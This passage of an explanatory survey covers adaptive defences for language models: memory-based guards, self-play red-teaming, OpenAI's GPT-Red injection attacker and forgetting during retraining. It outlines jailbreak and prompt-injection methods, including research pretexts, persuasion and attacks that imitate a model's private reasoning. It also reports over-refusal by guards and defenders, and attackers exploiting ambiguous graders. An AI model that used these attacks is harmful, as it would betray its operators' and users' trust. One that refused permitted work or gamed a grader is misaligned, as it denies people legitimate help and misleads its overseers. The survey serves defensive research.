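In one example from *Membrane*, a user claimed to be studying the wildlife trade and asked where traffickers in South Africa sell ivory without getting caught. The guard let the request through as academic research. The researchers had paired it with a harmless request about where to watch and photograph elephants legally. Membrane used both requests to write a cell that blocks requests for criminal methods made under a research pretext and allows questions about observing wildlife lawfully.

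A cell for the homework tutor might block a self-described teacher who asks for a finished essay and allow one who asks for discussion questions. It would still block a real teacher who wants a sample essay.

Membrane files cells by the attacker's strategy, such as persuasion or encoding, so that one cell can apply to many subjects. After each pair of requests, it records whether the guard let the harmful one through, refused the harmless one, or got both right. A planner then chooses whether to create, update or delete a cell, or do nothing. Unlike SED, Membrane can therefore correct itself after a needless refusal, by broadening the description of allowed requests or deleting the cell that caused the refusal. A writer drafts the text, and an ordinary program rejects entries that are malformed, nearly identical to existing ones, or beyond the limit of 200 cells.

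When a request arrives, Membrane retrieves the cells closest to it in meaning. A language model acting as a critic discards those that do not apply, and the guard reads the rest before deciding.

The researchers built versions of the memory step by step to see what the pairing contributes. These are averages over undisguised harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak on HarmBench:

| Version of the memory | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests refused |
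|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | 4.3% |
| Raw past requests with the guard's verdicts | 42.4% | 1.9% |
| Structured cells about attacks only | 15.5% | 13.7% |
| Cells with room for both sides | 13.7% | 12.2% |
| The same cells, learned from harmful and harmless pairs | 13.2% | 3.7% |

Structured cells made the guard much better at stopping attacks but also much more likely to refuse harmless requests. Learning from pairs removed most of those refusals without letting more attacks through. Leaving a space for exceptions did little until the system had real harmless examples to put there.

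Exemptions written in advance may not be enough either. SafeHarbor also combines prohibitions with exemptions, but its developers generated the rules before deployment. In tests by Le and colleagues, it cut an agent's success at legitimate customer-management tasks from 87.1% to 39.4%.

### How well Membrane separates the two

The researchers combine both kinds of error in an F1 score:

F1 = 2(1 − ASR)(1 − FRR) / [(1 − ASR) + (1 − FRR)],

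where ASR is the attack success rate and FRR the false refusal rate. A guard that blocks everything scores zero, and so does one that blocks nothing. Unlike AdaptiveGuard's F1 score, this one does not depend on how many of the test's requests are attacks. It also gives no hint of how many people a small false refusal rate affects when attacks are rare.

With the memory frozen after an initial learning period, Membrane had the highest F1 score against all six jailbreak methods on both HarmBench and AgentHarm. On AgentHarm it refused 7–14% of harmless tasks, compared with 28–85% for the other guards.

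Membrane's restraint came partly from letting attacks through. On AgentHarm, it let through 53% of harmful tasks disguised with a persuasion method called PAP, and more than 40% under two other methods. GuardAgent let through 36% of the PAP tasks but refused 52% of harmless ones. Membrane's balance looks preferable for an agent that drafts documents, but neither guard is adequate alone for an agent that can move money.

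The low refusal rate also depended on the underlying model. The 7–14% range comes from Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model. With four other models, Membrane refused 11–48% of harmless AgentHarm tasks. With Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, it refused at least 35% under every attack method. The advantage over other guards may not carry over to a different model, so an operator would have to measure it again.

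HarmBench has no harmless requests, so the researchers had a language model write some. Human raters found that these hardly looked suspicious, which made them easy to allow. On OR-Bench-Hard, a separate collection of harmless requests designed to look harmful, adding the memory cut refusals from 56.9% to 33.5%. The guard still refused a third of these harder requests, but the improvement extends beyond the researchers' own examples.

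They also tested whether cells learned from one jailbreak method help against others. On HarmBench, the average F1 score was 92.8 against the method the memory had learned from and 80.8 against unfamiliar methods, compared with about 61 for a guard without memory. On AgentHarm, the corresponding scores were 79.0 and 69.5. The guard without memory had already scored about 71 there, though on a somewhat easier mix of tests that included undisguised requests. So for agents, most of the protection against unfamiliar methods seems to have come from the guard model rather than from what the memory had learned.

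### Learning from live traffic

Tests with a frozen memory cannot show whether updates help while a system is in use, so the researchers kept one jailbreak method out of the initial learning, then sent Membrane a stream of requests using it, mixed with an equal number of harmless ones. Membrane had to decide on each request before that request could be used to update its memory, and no request appeared twice. There were 12 such streams, one for each of six jailbreak methods on each of two benchmarks.

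Updating the memory clearly improved the F1 score on 11 of the 12. The largest gain came against PAP on AgentHarm, where the score rose from 41.0 with a frozen memory to 73.2 by the end of the stream. The exception was PAIR, a method that repeatedly refines its prompts, on HarmBench. The frozen memory already scored 88.5 there, and updating added only 0.4.

Membrane's labels came from a model of a different family from the guard, which reviewed each interaction without seeing the benchmark's labels. On HarmBench, replacing this model's verdicts with the true ones changed the final F1 score by no more than 1.6 for any attack. This is better evidence than SED's that a defence can learn from a model's judgement, though HarmBench's harmful requests and their easy harmless counterparts are probably simpler to tell apart than the workplace tasks that misled SED's judge.

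The updates also increased false refusals on 11 of the 12 streams. On AgentHarm's PAP stream, they rose from 5.1% to 17.0%. Even a much smaller rise could block many legitimate requests in practice. On HarmBench's PAP stream, updating cut the attack success rate from 46.6% to 27.0% and raised false refusals from 2.5% to 5.4%. In the illustrative service, that would stop about 20 more attacks a day and refuse about 29,000 more legitimate requests. The F1 score nevertheless rose by 13.4.

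The stream also made learning easier than it would be in deployment, because the researchers paired every harmful request with a harmless counterpart. Real attackers do not supply these, so a deployed system would have to write its own, and the experiment did not test how well Membrane would do that. A poor counterpart could make the allow side of the cell too narrow, or so broad that attackers could exploit it.

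### Memory compared with retraining

*Membrane* provides the most direct comparison with retraining. It retrained the Qwen3-8B guard on the same requests that had supplied Membrane's initial memory, then tested both against jailbreak methods that neither had seen. The retrained guard let through 0.9% of attacks on average but refused 17.5–20.4% of harmless requests. Membrane, which kept updating during the test, let through 12.7% of attacks and refused 3.6–5.4% of harmless requests. Their average F1 scores were close, at 88.9 for the retrained guard and 90.9 for Membrane.

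The researchers then tried harmless requests from two outside collections, with Membrane's memory frozen:

| Guard | Refused on XSTest | Refused on OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, unchanged | 16.0% | 56.9% |
| With Membrane | 9.1% | 33.5% |
| Retrained | 52.5% | 94.1% |

The retrained guard had apparently become more suspicious of everything, which would explain why it stopped nearly all the unfamiliar attacks.

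Membrane's comparison, which trained the guard on a small, attack-heavy set, shows that a few dozen examples are safer as memory entries than as an entire training set. It does not show that retraining must cause so many refusals. The guard in *Rapid Response* was retrained with more safeguards against over-refusal and refused far fewer harmless messages.

Adding a rule to memory is usually faster than retraining. Membrane can write a cell with one call to a language model between two requests, while a round of retraining at Sangfor takes most of a day. A quick rule could protect users while an operator gathers enough examples to retrain. But retraining can be fast too, as AdaptiveGuard shows, and the checks before and after an update take most of the time. SED and Membrane are quick partly because nobody tests a new rule on a range of ordinary requests before it takes effect.

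Memory also shifts some of the computation from updating the defence to everyday use. On the researchers' hardware, Membrane took about 13 seconds to check a request. Removing the critic reduced this to a little over 2 seconds but slightly lowered the F1 score. SED avoids a separate check by placing rules in the agent's prompt. On coding tasks, its agent used less computation than the undefended one because it refused harmful requests early. That comparison excludes the computation used by the judge, which read all 1,424 episodes in that test to find the 96 that SED learned from.

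Written rules are easier for people to inspect. An operator can read the Developer Mode rule and see that it might also apply to a novelist, but could not see this in a retrained guard's weights. However, people cannot always predict from a rule how an agent will apply it. Noor and Jiang saw agents refuse legitimate requests even when the rule they were given contained the right exception.

A new rule should also have a more contained effect than a change in weights, because it can influence only the requests for which the system retrieves it. How contained the effect is depends on how selective the retriever is. In one of SED's tests, the retriever attached safety rules to all 250 harmless prompts. The share that the agent answered fell only from 97.6% to 96.0%, but a badly written rule could have affected many more prompts than its name suggested.

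Le and colleagues also found that some attacks succeeded because SED had no suitable rule or did not retrieve it. In other cases, the agent had the right rule but broke it. One agent leaked customers' feedback to an outside address, and another reply opened with a refusal but then included the harmful material as an example. Rules in a prompt are only instructions, so attackers who can get a model to act against its training can probably get it to break these rules too. A separate guard such as Membrane at least does not leave the decision to the agent under attack.

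A rule that stands alone is easy to delete. An operator who finds a bad cell in Membrane can remove it without retraining anything. Deletion is harder once the system has combined several lessons. SED may merge a new rule into an old one or rewrite a parent rule to cover a whole family, and Membrane updates a cell by overwriting it. If the newest lesson was wrong, deleting the combined rule would also remove protection learned from earlier attacks. To roll back a change, the operator needs the earlier wording of each rule and a record of which episode led to each change.

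## Training a model against an attacker that also learns

Developers can also train the protected model itself to resist attacks, so that it depends less on a guard or a list of rules. This training requires many attacks, and a fixed collection covers only the patterns already in it.

In self-play, an attacker model and a defender model learn by playing against each other, so the attacks the defender trains on keep changing. Once the defender resists a trick, the attacker gets no reward for it and has to find another. Both models usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes something, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to write similar things if the reward was high.

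The contest has a compact mathematical form:

min over π_A, max over π_D of E[r(y_A, y_D)].

Here π_A and π_D are the attacker's and the defender's policies, which determine what each one writes. The attacker sends message y_A, the defender responds with y_D, and a judge gives the exchange a score r. E is the average over many exchanges. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it, so the game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss.

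### One model in both roles

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe Self-RedTeam, a system they first released in 2025. One language model plays both attacker and defender. It rewrites a request as an attack, then answers the attack under different instructions. In each role, it first writes reasoning that is hidden from the other role.

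If every message were harmful, the defender could win by refusing everything. The attacker therefore also rewrites harmless requests to look suspicious, and it wins if the defender refuses one. With the homework tutor, the attacker might turn a harmful request into the false teacher's plea for a sample essay. It might also turn a harmless request into one the tutor should still answer, such as a message from a pupil whose *Macbeth* essay is due tomorrow, asking why the witches matter.

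A classifier called WildGuard acts as judge. It decides whether the message was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the response was a refusal. With h as the reward for avoiding harm and r as the reward for refusing only when appropriate, the main outcomes are:

| Message | Defender's response | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | h + r |
| Harmful | Gives harmful help | −h − r |
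| Harmless | Helps | h + r |
| Harmless | Refuses | h − r |

The attacker receives the opposite reward. It also earns a reward for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless, which preserves the mix the defender sees.

On an even mix, a defender that refused everything would average h, while a perfect one would average h + r. The harmless messages make refusing everything score worse than judging well, but a defender that refuses everything can still outscore one that makes many mistakes. In one test run, self-play without the private reasoning moved Llama-3.1-8B towards blanket refusal. It answered only 52.8% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, down from 98.4%. With the reasoning, it answered 85.2%.

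Training on these rewards could also make the model worse at ordinary conversation. To counter this, Liu and colleagues added a supervised term that simultaneously trains the model to reproduce about 30,000 answers its original version gave to ordinary requests. Their results for Qwen2.5-14B show the term's drawbacks and benefits. The last column is the share of comparisons in which a judge model preferred Qwen's answers to GPT-4o's.

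| Version of the model | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | Harmless lookalikes answered | Conversation win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Trained on fixed attacks, with supervised term | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play alone | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Self-play with supervised term | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

The supervised term restored the conversation score but removed some of the protection. The private reasoning may have caused part of the earlier drop in that score, because a version trained by self-play without the reasoning kept a win rate of 37.7% with no supervised term.

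Self-play was clearly better than training on fixed attacks on this model and this test. The gap was narrower on Llama-3.1-8B, where 21.4% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded after self-play and 25.9% after training on fixed attacks. On the same Llama model, training on fixed attacks gave slightly better protection against HarmBench's disguised requests. The requests that the attacker rewrote during training also came from WildJailbreak, so the WildJailbreak test favours methods trained on similar material.

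Results against adaptive attackers were mixed. X-Teaming, which builds up an attack over several turns, succeeded on 76% of harmful requests against the original Qwen2.5-14B and on 66% after self-play. PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. Judges other than WildGuard scored these tests, which is some evidence that the model had not merely learned to score well with its training judge. The paper's headline reduction of "up to 95%" matches a much easier test, in which Llama-3.1-8B's failure rate on plain harmful requests fell from 6.3% to 0.3%.

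### What the equilibrium theorem proves

Liu and colleagues support self-play with a theorem about its ideal end point, a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. According to the theorem, if the attacker and the defender reach such an equilibrium, the defender gives a safe response to every possible message.

The proof assumes that an unsafe response scores −1, any safe response scores at least zero, and a refusal scores exactly zero. Suppose the players are at an equilibrium, but one message, such as a false claim to be a teacher, would still get an unsafe response. The attacker could send that message every time and bring the average score down to −1. An attacker at equilibrium must already be doing at least that well, and −1 is the lowest possible score, so the average is already −1. But then the defender could raise the average to zero by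 refusing everything. At an equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching strategies, so no such message can exist.

The argument is short because the theorem requires little of the defender. A tutor that refuses every request satisfies its conclusion. "Safe" also means only that the judge scores a message as safe, so the guarantee doesn't cover messages that fool the judge.

The actual training also differs from the theorem in that refusing a harmless request earns h − r, which need not be zero. Liu and colleagues respond by restricting the game to defenders that don't refuse harmless requests, and they write that the theorem then applies unchanged. The conclusion may hold, but the proof needs a repair, because it relied on switching to a defender that refuses everything, which the restriction excludes. A repaired proof would need a permitted defender that answers every message safely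 while still helping with the harmless ones. That defender would have to tell harmless requests from harmful ones, which is the hard part of the problem.

Most importantly, the theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training will reach one, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They point out that their defender ended up winning nearly every exchange with its own attacker. X-Teaming's 66% success rate suggests that the defender was still far from safe against all attacks, although the theorem covers a game with a single message and X-Teaming uses several.

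### Why the players may circle instead

Even a very simple game can fail to settle. Suppose a pupil has two tricks, claiming to be a teacher and asking the tutor to improve a one-line draft, and the tutor's guard has to divide its attention between them. Let x be positive when the guard watches mainly for drafts and negative when it watches mainly for false teachers. Let y be positive when the pupil mainly claims to be a teacher and negative when she mainly sends drafts. Her success, compared with what she would get if both sides split evenly, is

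f(x, y) = xy.

The value of f is positive when the pupil favours the trick that the guard neglects. The developer adjusts x to make f smaller, and the pupil adjusts y to make it larger. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, where the guard watches for both tricks equally and the pupil uses them equally.

Now let both sides learn in small steps of size η, each moving in the direction that helps most against the other's present position:

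x′ = x − ηy and y′ = y + ηx.

When the two new values are squared and added, the terms containing xy cancel, leaving

x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

The squared distance from equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step. With η = 0.1, the distance itself grows about 1.64 times in 100 steps. One lap, starting from x = 1 and y = 0, looks like this:

| Step | Guard (x) | Pupil (y) | Distance from equilibrium |
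|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, watches for drafts | 0.00, uses both tricks | 1.00 |
| 16 | −0.03, watches for both | 1.08, claims to be a teacher | 1.08 |
| 32 | −1.17, watches for teachers | −0.06, uses both tricks | 1.17 |
| 47 | −0.04, watches for both | −1.26, sends drafts | 1.26 |
| 63 | 1.37, watches for drafts | −0.01, uses both tricks | 1.37 |

Each update was a sensible response to the opponent's latest behaviour, but after 63 steps the guard was neglecting false teachers again, and more than before. The spam filter that Dalvi and colleagues retrained on padded messages went through the same kind of cycle.

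Smaller steps slow the drift but don't reverse it. With η = 0.01, a lap takes about 628 steps and adds 3% to the distance from the equilibrium instead of 37%. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) explains the drift geometrically. The ideal path is a circle around the equilibrium, but each step is a short straight line along the tangent, so it always ends slightly outside the circle.

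Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, showed that this circling also occurs in many other games. They studied a broad family of learning methods in which each player favours the options that have done best so far, with a penalty for committing too heavily to one. They also made the steps infinitely small, which removes the outward drift. If a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their options, then from almost every starting point the players keep returning arbitrarily close to where they began.

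Their proof rests on two facts. A quantity that works like the distance in the example stays constant, so the players can neither settle at the equilibrium nor move ever further from it. A set of neighbouring starting points also keeps its volume as learning proceeds, so it can never shrink to a single point. Poincaré's recurrence theorem of 1890 then implies that the path must return.

A player has low regret if it does nearly as well on average as it would have done with the best fixed choice in hindsight. All players can have low regret while their strategies keep changing, so good average results do not show that the contest has settled.

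Learning does converge if the game has a single equilibrium, in which each side sticks to one option. Otherwise the players abandon the options that no equilibrium uses and cycle among the rest. The tutor example produces cycles because it assumes that watching for one trick means neglecting the other. A language model large enough to learn to resist both would not need to cycle. Whether self-play makes lasting progress therefore depends partly on how much resistance to one attack comes at the expense of resistance to another, which has to be determined by experiment.

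### Averaging, looking ahead and remembering

Some training methods update the players in turn. *MAGIC* (2026), for example, trains separate attacker and defender models and freezes each while the other learns. In the game xy, if the pupil responds to the guard's new position instead of its old one, the quantity x² + y² − ηxy stays exactly constant, so the players keep circling but no longer spiral outward.

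Because the players circle the equilibrium, averaging their positions cancels out those on opposite sides. In the example with η = 0.1, the players are 1.64 from the equilibrium after 100 steps, but the average of their positions over those steps is about 0.26 away. Standard results guarantee that averages approach equilibrium in well-behaved games if the players' positions stay within fixed bounds and the steps are small enough for the length of the run.

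Neural networks don't form well-behaved games in this sense, so Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, looked for a method whose final version would be close to equilibrium. They studied generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial data, such as images, and a second learns to distinguish it from real data. They proved that ordinary simultaneous steps diverge in the game xy. Common modifications, such as adding momentum or training one network more often than the other, narrowed the cycle in their example but did not remove it.

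Their solution was the optimistic update:

x′ = x − 2ηy + ηy_prev and y′ = y + 2ηx − ηx_prev,

where x_prev and y_prev are the positions one step earlier. Each player takes its ordinary step and adds a correction, on the guess that the opponent is about to move as it has just moved. From the same start and with the same step size as before, the distance falls to about 0.61 after 100 steps instead of rising to 1.64. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that the final position converges for a whole class of games like xy. For real networks they had only experiments, in which optimistic training produced better artificial images and DNA sequences. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) gets a similar effect by taking a trial step first and using what it reveals to correct the real one.

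Developers of language models most visibly use a simpler remedy, which is to train against more than the latest opponent. This resembles fictitious play, in which each player responds to everything the opponent has done so far. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) dates the study of that method to shortly after John von Neumann's founding work on zero-sum games. A guard that trains on the pupil's whole history sees both tricks in every round, so it is less likely to swing from one to the other.

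*CoER* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, keeps a population of past opponents, and *DACE* (2026) mixes earlier attacks into the defender's training. *Peer Pressure* (2026) trains whole populations of attackers and defenders on software security, where it can check an attack by running the code. These methods make it harder for an attacker to exploit a weakness that the defender had already repaired, but none of them guarantees convergence for a language model.

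### When the attacker keeps using one trick

An attacker that finds a reliable trick has little incentive to look for others. If it uses that trick almost every time, the defender gets almost no practice against anything else.

*DACE* gives this collapse a precise definition. It sorts attacks into types, measures how evenly the attacker uses them and divides by the highest possible value:

H(p) / log |B|,

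where p is the share of attacks of each type, H is entropy (a standard measure of how evenly shares are spread), and |B| is the number of types. An attacker that uses ten types equally scores 1. One that uses a single type 91% of the time and the other nine 1% each scores about 0.22. Collapse means that the score has fallen below a chosen threshold.

A defender that learns can slow this down, because the attacker stops being rewarded for a trick once the defender resists it. Liu and colleagues trained one attacker against a fixed defender, and 86.3% of its attacks ended up using the same tactic. The attacker kept writing about disinformation campaigns even when its starting requests were about other subjects. In self-play, where the defender also learned, no tactic made up more than 30% of the attacks.

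*TriPlay-RL* (2026) found something similar. Its attacker had a diversity score of 0.588 when it trained in repeated rounds against changing opponents and was penalised for repetition. The score fell to 0.514 without the penalty and to 0.156 without the repeated rounds.

But a changing opponent may only postpone the problem. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports that updating the defender delayed the narrowing of attacks, but the difference had disappeared by the 24th iteration. Liu and colleagues stopped training after 200 steps, and the two studies used different methods, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that developers should keep measuring diversity throughout a run instead of assuming that self-play will maintain it. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) measures diversity after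 every attacker update and uses a criterion for collapse fixed in advance.

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), rewarding the attacker for variety slightly reduced its success on familiar tasks and increased it on unfamiliar ones. With some settings, the reward also made training collapse, and the researchers could not explain why.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

The largest published use of self-play for safety is GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI announced in July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that training the attacker used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. The work focuses on prompt injection, which OpenAI's earlier automated attacker also looked for in Atlas.

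GPT-Red and its defenders are separate models. Each round of training has seven steps:

1. Choose a task for the defender, such as finding information in a company's files, and choose which defender model will do it.
2. Choose the attacker's goal, such as stealing a password, and the place where it may plant text. This is usually a single tool response, for example one search result or one email.
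3. Let GPT-Red draft attacks, try them on the defender and revise them before it submits a final version.
4. Check that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. Insert the final attack and let the defender carry on with its task.
6. Reward the attacker if it achieved its goal, and the defender if it resisted the attack and completed its original task.
7. Update both models.

The validity check matters because an attacker under training will exploit any access it has, including access that no outsider would have. A criminal may be able to edit a web page that an agent visits, but not the agent's search program. OpenAI therefore uses ordinary programs and language models to reject attacks that break such limits. For jailbreaks, it also rejects messages that already contain the forbidden material and ask for a translation, since the user would learn nothing new from the answer.

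The experiments still included some flawed wins. In one, the defender had instructions not to use Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The automatic grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly used ambiguous cases like this as tricks. Learning from this one might make a defender less willing to answer in Chinese without making it safer.

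Completing the original task serves the same purpose here as the harmless requests in Self-RedTeam. An agent that ignored every email would resist injections in emails, but it couldn't summarise an inbox, so it wouldn't earn the full reward. Under this rule, the two sides' rewards don't always add up to zero, because a defender can resist the attack and still fail its task. Liu and colleagues' theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to this game, even as a description of its ideal end point.

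In preliminary experiments with only one defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI then trained it against many defenders, including some that were especially resistant to different kinds of attack. This rewards the attacker for finding the weaknesses of the particular model it faces. In a demonstration with nine frozen defenders, the researchers took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on the other eight. Many failed to transfer, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each opponent.

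### Checking for progress

Wallace and colleagues ran smaller experiments to test whether the attacker's learning helped the defender. They trained a small GPT-5 model against a fixed attacker, against a fixed attacker that could test and revise its attacks, and against an attacker trained by self-play. Training against the self-play attacker produced the fastest improvement and the best final resistance to held-out direct injections, where the attack comes in a message to the model rather than in something it reads.

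During self-play, the attacker's success rate repeatedly rose and fell as the attacker found a new strategy, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on. We can't tell from this pattern alone whether the models were making progress or circling, because the pupil's success in the game xy also rises and falls.

Testing old versions against new ones can separate the two. If the players are cycling through the same strategies, a later attacker will often lose to an earlier defender. In the table above, the pupil at step 16 does well against the step 0 guard because she claims to be a teacher and that guard watches for drafts. The pupil at step 47 has learned for longer but does badly against the same guard because she now sends drafts.

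Wallace and colleagues tested attackers from successive stages of training against defenders from earlier and later stages. Later attackers almost always did better against every defender, and early ones did poorly against all of them. The defender's resistance on held-out tests also rose fairly steadily. These results are good evidence against circling in that experiment, which covered one family of tasks with clear rules. An attacker trained against a fixed defender improved mainly against that defender and did worse against others.

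### How well GPT-5.6 resisted attacks

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks generated by the finished GPT-Red, which had trained against models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 therefore never took part in self-play with GPT-Red. Earlier versions of the attacker had supplied attacks for previous releases, so the attacker and the production models improve in turn across releases.

All the results below are the developer's own measurements. The 0.05% figure comes from OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), and the others come from the paper.

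| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result | Relation to its training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeeded | Same attacker |
| Hardest held-out sets | 50–89% resisted | Stronger attacks, or unfamiliar tasks |
| New injection exercise | Under 4% succeeded | Same attacker, unfamiliar scenarios |
| Attacks written by people for a 2025 competition | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error | Different attackers, fixed attacks |

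The first figure means one success in every 2,000 attempts, averaged over many kinds of attack. In one especially effective kind, the attacker writes text that imitates the model's private reasoning, so that the model treats a planted instruction as its own idea. Of a set of these attacks collected from a specialised attacker, about 4% worked on GPT-5.6. That is far below the roughly 95% that worked on GPT-5.1, but about 80 times the overall rate.

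The hardest sets test generalisation more directly. The researchers ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out some datasets and all software tasks in which the agent writes and runs code. Resistance rose above 50% on all these sets and reached 89% on the best. Between 11% and almost half of the attacks in each set were therefore still graded as successful, though some of those grades were errors.

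This split is harder than a random one because the model trains on weak attacks and then has to resist strong ones. But the same attacker produced both halves, so they may share its patterns. The competition attacks avoid this problem, but people wrote them before GPT-5.6 existed and could not adapt them to it.

In the new injection exercise, GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, but fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. At a 4% success rate, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success about a third of the time. GPT-Red's weights had not yet been updated by training against GPT-5.6, so another round of training could reveal weaknesses that this exercise missed, as could outsiders using their own methods.

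GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of these scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human attackers. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. They also acknowledge that it has had less training on image attacks, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks, so its results on written injections are weak evidence about these other attacks.

OpenAI reports that the extra resistance did not reduce GPT-5.6's ordinary capabilities, and that it checked specifically for needless refusals. The announcement gives no figures for either finding. Such a test could easily miss a rise in needless refusals as small as the tenth of a percentage point in the illustrative service.

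## Forgetting old attacks and changing ordinary behaviour

A defence that learns to stop a new attack may become worse at stopping earlier ones. A neural network uses the same weights to classify every message, so changing them to stop a new attack can also change how it classifies old attacks. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

Suppose the homework tutor's guard learned last month to block pupils who claim to be teachers. This month the developer retrains it on messages in cipher and some ordinary requests, including a few from real teachers. The teachers' requests train the guard to treat messages from teachers as harmless. Last month's training set balanced such requests with examples of pupils posing as teachers, but this month's has none, so the retraining won't penalise the guard if it starts letting those pupils through again.

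The same point can be put mathematically. Training lowers a number called the loss, which is large when the guard makes many mistakes. Let L_old be the loss on old attacks and L_new the loss on the new data. One small training step of size η on the new data changes the old loss by about

ΔL_old ≈ −η ∇L_old · ∇L_new,

where ∇ marks the gradient, the direction in which a loss rises fastest. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the step improves protection against both attacks. If they point in opposite directions, it weakens the old protection, and if they are at right angles it does almost nothing to it. So forgetting isn't inevitable, and how bad it gets depends on which attacks follow which.

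### A table of protection

To measure forgetting, a developer has to test old attacks again after every update. Let R(i,j) be the share of attempts at attack j that the defence stops after update i. Here is a table for three updates to the tutor's guard, with invented numbers:

| | False teacher | One-line draft | Cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| After update 1, on false teachers | 90% | 40% | 10% |
| After update 2, on drafts | 95% | 92% | 15% |
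| After update 3, on ciphers | 60% | 90% | 96% |

After T updates, average forgetting is the best earlier protection minus the final protection, averaged over every attack except the newest:

F = [1/(T − 1)] Σ_{j<T} [max_{i<T} R(i,j) − R(T,j)].

The guard's protection has fallen from 95% to 60% against false teachers and from 92% to 90% against drafts, so average forgetting is (35 + 2) / 2 = 18.5 percentage points. Yet its average protection over all three attacks has risen from 47% to 67% to 82%. A developer who watched only that average would miss that the share of false teachers getting through had risen from 5% to 40%.

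Some studies instead report backward transfer, which compares final protection with protection immediately after the guard learned each attack. Here it is −16 points, a smaller loss than the forgetting figure because it excludes the extra protection against false teachers that the guard gained from update 2 and then lost.

### The first measurements, on image classifiers

Researchers first measured this kind of forgetting in image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. An attacker changes the pixels, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gives the wrong name. Developers defend the classifier by training it on pictures changed in this way.

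Zhou and Hua (2024), in *Defense without Forgetting*, trained classifiers on one attack after another. Their easy attack, FGSM, alters a picture in a single step. The hard one, PGD, takes many small steps. These are the final accuracies on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

| Training method | FGSM first: accuracy on FGSM | then on PGD | PGD first: accuracy on PGD | then on FGSM |
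|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training in sequence | 34.9% | 35.2% | 17.1% | 60.2% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 48.6% | 40.5% | 24.4% | 45.2% |
| AIR, their own method | 53.4% | 44.1% | 43.0% | 52.3% |
| Both attacks at once | 49.8% | 42.6% | 42.6% | 49.8% |

With plain training, the classifier that learned the hard attack first ended up about 25 points worse against it than one trained on both attacks at once. When the other attack came first, the shortfall on it was about 15 points. Order mattered far more on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A classifier trained on FGSM and then PGD still got 96.5% of the FGSM pictures right, but one trained on PGD and then FGSM got only 2.6% of the PGD pictures right.

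Zhou and Hua suggest that a classifier fits an easy attack too closely, because there is little to learn, and loses the more general resistance it had. Attack strength had a similar effect. After training on a strong version of PGD and then a weak one, accuracy against the strong version was 10.9%, compared with 36.6% after training on both together. But their results on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, don't fit this pattern. The classifier that learned the hard attack first was nearly as accurate against it as one trained on both attacks together (20.9% versus 21.5%), and the larger shortfall came in the easy-to-hard order. Order clearly matters, but learning hard attacks first isn't consistently worse.

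*Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) sets a more realistic task. After thorough training on one attack, the defence must learn eight more, using only ten pictures per class for each new attack and without keeping the pictures. For each class under each attack, it stores a prototype, the average of the network's internal representations of those pictures. Later updates train on the stored prototypes along with the new pictures, which helps the classifier preserve the old boundaries between classes.

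On CIFAR-10, average accuracy over all the attacks seen so far fell from 94.5% after the first attack to 78.2% after the ninth. This decline reflects both forgetting and the difficulty of learning a new attack from so few images. A shorter test with four attacks better isolates the effect of the prototypes. Average accuracy was 85.3% with them and 78.5% without them.

The method also keeps the original classifier, which Wang and colleagues call the target model, alongside the defence model. A small third network estimates whether a picture has been altered and weights the two models' answers accordingly. Combining the models this way raised accuracy on unaltered pictures from 55.9% to 95.8% without changing accuracy on attacks. This gain relies on the third network detecting altered pictures, and none of the attackers in these tests tried to fool that network because they did not know about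 the defence.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes a store of old attacks into each new training set so that errors on them count again. Zhou and Hua point out that privacy rules may prevent a developer from keeping old data, and that training on everything takes more computation with each new attack. For a language-model service, the store would hold users' messages, many of them harmful. A small store also preserves defences only against the attacks it contains.

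Sood, Gungor and Rosing (2026), in *COPA*, try to get more out of a small store. COPA trains a language model against prompt injections and keeps 60 old examples, each with a safe answer and an unsafe one. For each example it calculates a margin,
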